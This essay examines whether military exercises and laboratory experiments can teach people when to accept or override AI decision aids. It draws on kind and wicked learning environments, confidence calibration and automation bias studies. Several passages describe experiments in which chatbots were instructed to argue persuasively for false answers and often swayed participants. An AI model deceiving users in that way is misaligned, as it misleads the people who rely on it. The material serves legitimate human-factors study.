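# Kind and wicked learning environments: can military exercises teach when to rely on AI?

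## When experience teaches good judgment and when it misleads

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Military versions label aircraft on a radar screen as friendly or hostile, mark vehicles in aerial photographs, or propose a plan of attack. For each recommendation, a soldier or analyst makes an accept-or-override decision, either following the advice or rejecting it and acting on their own judgment.

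People get better at most decisions by making them and seeing what happens. Whether they get better at deciding when to rely on AI depends on what they see. Psychologists who study judgment call a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and when what people learn there matches the situation in which they will use it. They call it wicked when feedback is missing or misleading, or comes from situations that differ systematically from the ones that matter. Armed forces do most of their practising in exercises, so it matters a good deal whether exercises are kind or wicked environments for learning when to rely on AI.

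### Four results of one decision

The AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or override it, which gives four possible outcomes. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is the most common form of automation bias, a term that also covers failing to act because the automation gave no alert. Researchers call a tendency to override right advice algorithm aversion.

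Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment on used cars. They showed 240 people 16 sales listings each, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. A language model gave an answer for every listing. Three car experts had independently determined the correct answers, or ground truth, and the researchers picked listings so that the AI was right three times in four. The results across all trials were as follows:

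| | AI right (75% of trials) | AI wrong (25% of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Wrong acceptance: 15.3% |
| User overrides | Wrong override: 20.8% | Correct override: 9.7% |

The participants reached the right answer about 64% of the time. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have scored 75%. They overrode right advice twice as many times as wrong advice, partly because there was three times as much right advice. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough for their correct overrides to make up for their mistaken ones.

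The table covers used-car buyers judging prices, not soldiers judging targets, but it shows why a single score, such as how often a crew agrees with its software, is a poor measure of skill. A crew can raise its agreement rate by trusting the software more, without getting any better at spotting errors.

### The physician who spread typhoid

The decision researcher Robin Hogarth introduced the terms kind and wicked in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, using a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells it. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. His predictions were always correct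 because he was infecting the patients himself by not washing his hands between examinations.

His feedback was frequent and unambiguous, and it confirmed his judgment every time. But he never saw how the same patients would have fared if he had not touched them. Hogarth made the general point in an earlier chapter that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternative would have led to. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, adds that a wicked environment can do worse than leave people ignorant, because it may make them confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

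Sometimes feedback never arrives. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on business expertise, quotes a passage on emergency-room doctors from Hogarth's book. The doctors send minor cases home to the family physician and serious ones to another ward, and rarely find out how either turned out. Feedback can also be selective, arriving for some choices but not others. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) give the example of managers, who learn how the people they hired performed but never learn about those they turned away. Similarly, retailers know exactly what demand was when they have stock left over, but when they sell out they know only that it was higher than their stock. Over time, retail managers come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial incentive to be accurate.

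### Six relations between practice and use

Hogarth and colleagues sharpened the distinction by separating the learning setting, where a person gains experience, from the target setting, where the person applies it. For a soldier, the learning setting is usually an exercise and the target setting an operation. They then examined how the information in the two settings overlaps and found six possibilities, two of them kind and four wicked. They illustrated these with a personnel manager who predicts job performance from a test score. Each military counterpart here is hypothetical.

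- Case A: the two settings match perfectly. Test scores predict performance without error. An analyst practises on the same sorts of photographs that the operation will bring, and a warning light on the software comes on whenever its label is wrong and at no other time.
- Case B: they match apart from random error. Scores predict performance, but loosely. The warning light now misses some wrong labels and comes on for a few right ones, and does so at the same rate in the exercise and in the field.
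- Case C: part of the target setting is missing from practice. The manager has no performance data on low scorers, because nobody hired them. A headquarters sends patrols only to the sites its officers accepted from the software's list, and never hears what stood at the sites they rejected.
- Case D: practice covers more than the target setting does, and the learner does not know it. The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed. A unit learns to trust a vehicle detector on a mixture of exposed and camouflaged vehicles, then meets an enemy who camouflages everything.
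- Case E: the settings overlap only in part, because something systematic has distorted the experience. New employees get excellent mentors, so the test that selected them looks better than it is. Software predicts ambushes, commanders send patrols to the predicted places, and the patrols draw the fire that then counts as a correct prediction.
- Case F: the settings share nothing relevant. The manager judges candidates by their looks. An officer judges a recommendation by how polished the display is, when polish has no connection with being right.

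The typhoid physician belongs under case E, where a prediction makes itself come true. So does anyone who faces cases C and D at once, as a military unit plausibly could.

The classification matters mostly because it suggests different remedies. A kind environment provides the conditions for accurate judgment, so errors come from the person, and more practice or better instruction may help. In a wicked environment, the task itself produces errors, and more cases may not correct them. The headquarters that checks only accepted sites can repeat its exercise a hundred times without learning more about its rejections. People usually don't notice the problem. Hogarth and colleagues describe matching as the default, meaning that people assume what they learned carries over. They also admit that even someone who knows that observations are missing has no clear rule for correcting the gap.

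### Building a kind environment

If accurate intuition requires kind environments, it makes sense to build some, as Hogarth and colleagues propose. They point to experiments on simulated experience, in which people watch the outcomes of a chance process one after another and then judge the probabilities. Soyer's *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* reports two such experiments. One used seven well-known probability problems, and the other asked people to make investment decisions from the results of a regression analysis, a statistical method for relating one quantity to others. Even participants with little statistical knowledge gave accurate answers after experiencing the simulated outcomes.

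Larrick and Feiler use video games as the model of a kind learning environment. A game has stable rules and clear cues, gives instant feedback, and lets players fail hundreds of times with little at stake, which encourages them to experiment. Flight simulators similarly let trainee pilots practise for many circumstances without suffering the consequences of their mistakes.

In the probability experiments, the simulation drew from the same process that people had to judge, so the practice was certain to match the problem. The designer of a war game cannot be sure that the game matches how the enemy will behave, or how an AI system will perform in places its training data did not cover. Simulation can give prompt and complete feedback on nearly anything, but that alone does not make the practice resemble the operation, and people can learn to do well in the game without learning to judge the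 real situation.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fireground commanders, who often settled on a good course of action without comparing alternatives. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back an answer stored in memory. Two conditions for trusting an intuition follow from this account.

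The first condition is validity, a stable relation between cues a person could observe and what turns out to be true. There are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse or that a newborn baby has an infection. The public has no such signs of a share's future price, because if it did, the price would already have moved. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

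Kahneman and Klein name poker and warfare as environments that are highly valid but also substantially uncertain. In both, the best moves reliably improve the odds but do not guarantee success. This is encouraging for exercise designers because it implies that there is something to learn from war. However, Kahneman and Klein offer warfare only as an example and do not assemble evidence for it. They also place long-term forecasts of political events among the tasks with practically no validity, and many military judgments depend on such forecasts.

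A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew the candidates and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman called it the illusion of validity. He and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce a very firm opinion. They advise looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning it.

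Even with that history, a professional may be skilled in some tasks of a job and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at detecting fraud. The idea owes a lot to the psychologist James Shanteau, whose *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that competence depends partly on the task, as well as on the expert's knowledge and abilities. Kahneman and Klein report his two lists of occupations. The list of occupations in which researchers had found real expertise includes photo interpreters, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges. The list of those in which experienced people performed poorly includes intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both.

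Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts may study the same enemy, but their tasks differ. Photo interpreters work with static material, which Shanteau counted as favourable to good performance, along with predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback. Analysts judging a foreign government tend to lack most of these conditions. Kahneman and Klein suggest that analysts may get ample feedback on short-term questions and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. In *Reducing Analytic Error*, an article on intelligence work, Johnston also distinguishes between an analyst's tasks, writing that experts do better than novices at recognising patterns and solving problems but that their forecasts are unreliable. Shanteau's lists, which date from 1992, are therefore better read as a warning about tasks than as a ranking of professions.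 Both jobs have also changed somewhat since then.

### Learning the aid's errors as well as the world

Someone who works with an AI system has to learn when the system is wrong, as well as how to do the task itself. A photo interpreter may be excellent at reading pictures and still not know which ones the software misreads. Validity therefore has a narrower meaning for the decision to accept or override the system than it did for the firefighter. Cues that the user can see must predict when the system is wrong.

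How well they must predict it is a matter of arithmetic. Take a choice between two options, and let *a* be the share of the AI's advice that is right. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice that the user overrides, and *r* the share of right advice that the user overrides. The user then decides correctly in a proportion

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

of cases. Accepting everything gives *a*. Overriding therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*w* is larger than *ar*, which is to say only if

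*w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When advice is right 75% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if the user overrides wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. The car buyers' ratio was about 1.4. When advice is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. As an aid improves, users therefore need cues that better distinguish wrong advice from right, but they see fewer errors from which to learn those cues.

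This calculation is based on all mistakes being equally bad, which they seldom are in war. If wrongly accepting the AI's advice does ten times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, the threshold for the 95% aid drops from 19 to 1.9. A commander may then reasonably override a good deal of sound advice, and a crew that does so is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. The calculation also applies only when there are two options. With more than two, a user can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one.

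People readily pick up cues that have no such validity. In the car experiment, half the participants saw two further opinions from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two opinions agreed. Agreement therefore carried no information, yet participants accepted the advice more often when they saw it. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Overall, participants who saw the extra opinions accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Kahneman and Klein's account would lead one to expect much the same, since two opinions that fit together feel like strong evidence. Agreement might be a good sign in a working system, but the only way to find out is to compare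 it with a record of when the system was right.

Such a record seems to matter for the cruder question of whether an adviser is generally reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people came to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on one that was always wrong, but only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers. A soldier who has correctly learned that a system is right nine times in ten still has the harder task of recognising when it is wrong.

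A further difficulty is that armed forces are likely to want AI where it outperforms people, and people may be poorly placed to correct it there. According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms clearly beat people in two sorts of environment. One has weak regularities, which a formula exploits more consistently than a person can, and the other is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. In the first, the human has little independent basis for correcting the machine. In the second, errors are rare and the human is probably not looking. Kahneman and Klein still want people to monitor algorithms' performance and watch for changes in the environment, but they acknowledge that this is hard because operators grow passive once an algorithm is in charge.

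### A matter of degree

No real environment is simply kind or simply wicked. Feedback can be fairly prompt or somewhat biased, and an exercise can resemble an operation in its terrain but not in its enemy. Hogarth and colleagues write that kindness varies along a continuum, with case A kinder than B, and B kinder than E or F, and that they aimed only to classify environments. They grant that a very noisy case B may allow worse predictions than a case C with missing data, but they still distinguish the two because the cause of error is random in B and systematic in C.

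That answer is fair, but it means the labels "kind" and "wicked" cannot be used to rank two exercises, and calling an exercise kind does not show that anyone will predict well after it. The labels are more useful for diagnosing what is wrong with an exercise, since more repetitions may help with noisy feedback but will not recover outcomes that nobody collected.

Commoncog's essay argues that Hogarth used kind and wicked to describe the conditions under which a person learns, though readers often treat them as fixed properties of a field such as medicine or investing. People can change some of those conditions. A hospital, for example, could send case outcomes back to its emergency doctors. On this reading, calling war wicked settles little about whether a military exercise can teach people when to rely on AI. That depends on the particular exercise, the particular AI system and the feedback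 its users actually get.

### Five questions

Hogarth's book contains a checklist for people who wonder whether to trust their own intuition. Using it, they consider how often they have made this kind of judgment, whether the feedback was clear and immediate, whether anything compromised it, and how much was luck. Combining the checklist with Kahneman and Klein's conditions and the comparison of learning and target settings gives five questions to ask about any exercise or operation in which people decide whether to rely on AI.

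1. Are there valid cues? Something the user can see at the moment of decision has to predict when the AI is wrong.
2. Is feedback prompt? The user should learn what was true while still able to remember what the screen showed and why the recommendation seemed good or bad.
3. Are there enough cases? What counts is the number of AI errors a person meets, which may be small even in a long exercise.
4. Does feedback cover both acceptances and overrides? If results arrive only for accepted recommendations, wrong overrides stay invisible.
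5. Does practice match the real task? The AI system, its data, the enemy's behaviour and the pressure on the user can each differ between the exercise and the operation.

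## Learning when an AI is right, with and without being shown the answers

Several laboratory experiments published in 2026 tested whether people can learn when to rely on an AI. The experimenters controlled how often the AI was wrong, whether anything on the screen signaled its errors, and who saw the correct answers. The participants were students and members of the public, not soldiers. Those who saw the correct answers generally learned something, and those who did not mostly failed to. In one task, people learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In another, they learned only how good the AI had been so far, which did not protect them from its next mistake.

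### Reading a confidence score

Decision-support software often gives a confidence score, a percentage meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how reliable such scores are. Each of 200 people recruited online watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named a colour as having the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right or wrong and immediately saw whether that judgment was correct. Every colour in fact had the same number of dots, so participants could judge the AI's answer only from its confidence score.

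The AI was right half the time for everyone, but Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to four versions with different links between confidence and accuracy. The results were as follows:

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
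| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident version, participants had to discover for themselves that a score of 60% was a bad sign. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The median session took about nine minutes.

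The reversed version was much harder. People began below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign. Their average accuracy improved, but Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the group as non-learners, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other versions.

The AI's confidence scores were equally informative in all four versions. A participant who used them perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, even in the reversed version, where that meant accepting only the low-confidence answers. Even with a valid cue and immediate, complete feedback, 50 trials were not enough for many people to learn to use the cue when it meant the opposite of what they expected.

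### How one answer changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that gives each person two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how much the person believes the AI regardless of its confidence score. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much weight the person gives that score, and a negative *w* means the person trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%, and negative below 50%.

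Each trial has three steps:

1. The person converts the AI's confidence, *c*, into a perceived chance, *v*, that the AI is right: log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).
2. The person sees the result, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *g* − *v*, is the prediction error.
3. Both quantities shift in proportion to the error. The change in *b* is a learning rate times (*g* − *v*). The change in *w* is another learning rate times (*g* − *v*) × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

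This updating rule, called the Rescorla–Wagner rule, comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning. Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ between trust and sensitivity, and between right and wrong answers.

Suppose that someone in the overconfident group starts with trust *b* = 0.6 and sensitivity *w* = 0.6, which are close to the averages that Li and Steyvers estimated. The AI reports 70% confidence. The person's estimate of the log-odds that the AI is right is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, or a 75% chance. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. After wrong answers, this group's learning rates averaged 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.25, and sensitivity to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.57. The next time the AI reports 70% confidence, the person will think it has a 68% chance of being right.

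Over 50 trials, such steps lowered the overconfident group's average trust from 0.62 to −1.9. At the start, participants took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time, and by the end they took it to mean about 13%.

In the reversed group, the learning rate for sensitivity after wrong answers averaged 0.50 among people who learned and 0.015 among those who did not. One wrong answer at 70% confidence would cut a learner's sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.28, but a non-learner's only to 0.59. By the last trial, sensitivity averaged −2.15 among learners and almost exactly zero among non-learners. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but had not learned that it meant the answer was more likely to be wrong.

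The model matched 75% of individual judgments, but it describes the failure to learn better than it explains it. Li and Steyvers identified the non-learners by their poor accuracy and estimated their learning rates from the same judgments, so low rates are more or less expected.

### Scores that do not separate right from wrong

Real confidence scores are often much less informative than those in the dots task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. A randomly chosen conjecture that it settled would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the dots task is more than 99%.

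An audit of AI agents answering questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. A user could learn from experience to read 98% as 82%, but not which answers were wrong, because right and wrong answers had nearly the same score. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, also found a wide range among models. Several did worse than a calibrated random baseline, while two did better than the human tester.

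The dots task was also easy because the AI was wrong so often. By the end, participants in the standard version were rejecting 82% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of about 8. Rejecting answers at that ratio would be better than accepting them all if the aid was right up to 89% of the time, but an aid that is right 95% of the time would require a ratio of 19. Users of such an aid could override only the answers with the very lowest scores, but they would take much longer to learn how low the cutoff should be. They would need about 500 trials to see 25 errors, while participants in the dots task saw about that many in 50.

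### When nobody shows the answers

Unlike in the dots task, participants in Jones and colleagues' study could think about the questions themselves, and some never saw the correct answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and answered each one again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, a helpful chatbot always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant.

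The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations. The table shows how many participants adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 of 420 people had conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
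| 4 (140 people advised by a chatbot) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiment 4 had 386 participants, of whom 263 made decisions and the others acted as human advisers. Percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the questions differed. Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question the participant had been unsure about, which made participants easy to persuade. Experiment 3 ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Experiment 3 is also the best test of feedback, because the researchers decided at random who would see the correct answers.

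When people weren't shown the answers, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how often they followed it. In experiment 3, people followed the unhelpful chatbot, which had made four errors in a row, somewhat more often than the helpful one, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

People who were shown the answers learned which chatbot to trust, but this did not always help them. In experiment 3, the chatbot's final answer was always wrong. Of the people who had seen a helpful chatbot get four questions right, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been very confident in, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally helpful chatbot without seeing the answers. The feedback had been accurate, prompt and complete, but it came from conversations that did not include the chatbot's errors, which makes this an example of Hogarth's case C.

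It is reasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record, and these participants had only four conversations to learn from. But they had learned how often the chatbot was right without learning to tell when it was wrong. People could learn this in the dots task because a number on the screen distinguished the AI's errors from its successes, whereas the chatbot argued fluently whether it was right or wrong.

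Other participants in experiment 3 received no arguments, only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. They were harder to sway, but the pattern was similar. When they saw the correct answers, 25% followed the helpful source and 6% the unhelpful one. When they did not, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that people were learning how good a cue the advice was, rather than building rapport with the chatbot. The result is relevant to military systems because many of them display a label and do not try to persuade anyone.

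People who never saw the correct answers still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, chatbots persuaded 81% of the participants who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer, but only 48% when arguing for a false one. Participants resisted many false claims, yet they then trusted the unhelpful chatbot as much as others trusted the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If so, a soldier who correctly overrides an AI may learn little about its reliability unless somebody later confirms that the override was right.

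Repetition alone also does not seem to make up for not seeing the answers. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate whether each of 160 photographed faces belonged to someone over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, but did not show them the person's actual age. People moved furthest towards the AI when it contradicted a belief they held firmly, and this remained true when the researchers split the data by round. It was also true of participants who knew how accurate the AI was overall.

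### Feedback that does not change beliefs

People may not revise their opinion of an AI even when they see every correct answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions. On each trial, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or answer for themselves, saw the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

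The researchers compared these ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. Suppose a person believes that the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get six of ten answers right. If the next answer is wrong, their estimate should fall to 6/11, or about 55%. On average, participants' ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would mean a fall to about 57%.

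*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that the average combined two different responses. After feedback, 67.3% of the ratings did not change at all, and the rest moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A rating was more likely to change the more an answer contradicted what the person expected of the AI.

An unchanged rating does not prove that a person learned nothing. They may round to the nearest ten, or not bother to move a slider by two or three points, and the correct adjustment gets smaller as evidence accumulates. Selecting only the ratings that changed makes people look more responsive than they are. But participants whose ratings never changed had room to improve. On average, they misjudged the AI's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points both before and after each task, while the other participants' average error fell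 from 30.5 points to 21.1.

*The Belief Update Gate* distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. People's beliefs about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what people do. The reanalysis did not directly model the third failure, but the first experiment by Jones and colleagues contains a likely example. Participants rated the unhelpful chatbot only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had adopted its final answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of the question, but the actual share was significantly higher. An exercise could miss this problem if it only measured how far soldiers trust their software, so it would also need to record what they accept and override.

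People's opinion of an AI can also carry over from one task to another. In the original experiment, people who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three or four points higher at the start of the next, though the tasks had little in common and the AI's accuracy differed greatly between them. A headquarters that uses one assistant both to summarise reports and to predict enemy movements might see something similar.

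### How kind were these tasks?

The five questions about learning environments give different answers for the three main tasks:

| Question | Dots with confidence scores | Chatbot advisers | Grammar, travel and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there valid cues? | Yes, almost perfect ones | The adviser's record, but little to mark a single error | The type of task, but little to mark a single error |
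| Is feedback prompt? | Immediate | After each conversation, or never | After each trial |
| Are there enough cases? | About 25 errors in 50 trials | None, two or four errors before the test | Seven, four or one in ten, depending on the task |
| Does feedback cover acceptances and overrides? | Both | Both, or neither | Both |
| Does practice match the real task? | Yes, the AI stays the same | Not when a helpful chatbot is suddenly wrong | Within a task, but not between tasks |

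The dots task is the kindest of these, and the chatbot task without answers is the most wicked. Staff work, in which officers at a headquarters turn reports into assessments and plans, usually lacks several advantages that even the harder tasks had. For example, every question in these experiments had a known answer, but an officer who rejects a predicted enemy route may never find out whether the enemy would have taken it. If a plan fails, the AI's advice is only one of many possible reasons.

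*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a task closer to this kind of work. It analysed the decisions of 26 people, each commanding one side in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Participants made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score when the game ended.

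Players who launched defensive aircraft late and gradually tended to score best. After a bad game, however, participants often left their defence as it was and delayed their attack, although delaying the attack mattered less. They had an accurate score within minutes but drew the wrong lesson about which decisions to change. The sample was small, and every participant had to wait for the final score, so the experiment cannot show that the delay caused the confusion. It does show that people who get prompt and accurate feedback on the outcome may still not know which piece of advice was at fault.

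The laboratory tasks also had no enemy who could react. An opponent who knows what a vehicle detector looks for can build decoys that it mistakes for vehicles with high confidence. With enough decoys, high confidence would be a sign that the detector was wrong, as it was a sign of error in the reversed dots task that 44% of participants failed to master. The chatbots instructed to argue for false answers came closest to an opponent, and people were poor at recognising what the chatbots were doing. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the unhelpful chatbot rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations for its false statements.

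Finally, the aid in the dots task kept the same pattern of errors throughout, so the task did not test whether such learning survives a new kind of error or a new model. Participants also faced their last trials only minutes after their first. Li and Steyvers did not bring anyone back for a second session, so it is not known how much of the skill participants would have kept a week later.

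## Practising with an aid that fails, and with an aid that is later replaced

Unlike participants in the dots task, soldiers may meet kinds of error that their exercises left out, and the supplier may change the model inside their software after they have learned how it tends to behave. Experiments with a simulated spacecraft show how far practice with one kind of failure prepares people for another. Research on software updates examines how well people's experience with an aid serves them after the aid changes.

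### A warning compared with a failure

Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists in Berlin had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. The student can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Checking usually takes two to four of these readings, and the student has two minor tasks to do at the same time. Valid cues to the aid's errors are therefore available, but students see them only if they check.

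*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an early experiment with 24 participants. During training, a diagnostic aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the experimenters only told the others that it might fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was silent. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five participants across both groups (21%) followed it, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Five is too few to show whether the training prevented mistakes as well as encouraging checks.

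Bahner and colleagues then ran the experiment again, but this time the aid's failures in training were missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They told all 23 students in the analysis that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, one group met ten faults, and the aid raised no alarm for two of them. The experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had detected faults. For the other group, the aid caught all ten. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

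| | Practised with silent faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first silent fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second silent fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The warning alone did little to help people catch the first silent fault. Experiencing one helped a great deal, and even among the students who had only been warned, most caught the second. But an operator who learns this way on duty does so by missing a real fault.

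Experience with silent faults did not protect either group from the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students followed. On the nine earlier faults, when the aid was right, these students had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error. However, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

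A military vehicle detector could fail in the same two ways, by leaving a vehicle unmarked or by mislabelling it. If an exercise plants only wrong labels, analysts may learn to examine the marked vehicles closely but keep ignoring the unmarked ground. The exercise would be an example of Hogarth's case C, in which practice leaves out part of what the operation will contain. An aid may also make one kind of error more often than the other, and *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how this affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

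Bahner and colleagues see it as a good sign that people judge an aid's functions separately, since one function may be more reliable than another. But this is a problem when a function whose failures people have not practised is just as fallible. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. They note that a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray found the opposite pattern, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others. Biswas and colleagues also found that opinions carried over slightly between unrelated tasks. Each of the Berlin experiments had about two dozen students, so a trainer should not count on distrust either spreading or staying with one function.

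### What one earlier failure changes

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested practice with the same kind of failure in a larger experiment. It starts from the idea that two feedback loops govern how carefully people check. Each time the aid is right, a person who skipped the check saves effort and suffers no harm, which encourages them to skip the next one. A failure encourages them to check more carefully. The first loop is awkward for trainers because people learn to stop checking from accurate feedback.

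The researchers divided 88 students into four groups of 22. The aid gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start. Each group then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20% |
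| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 5% |

A single earlier failure of the same kind cut the error rate by about three quarters. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had the longer run, those with an early failure checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for those without one. The students with an early failure did not check significantly less over two hours, and their trust in the aid recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level.

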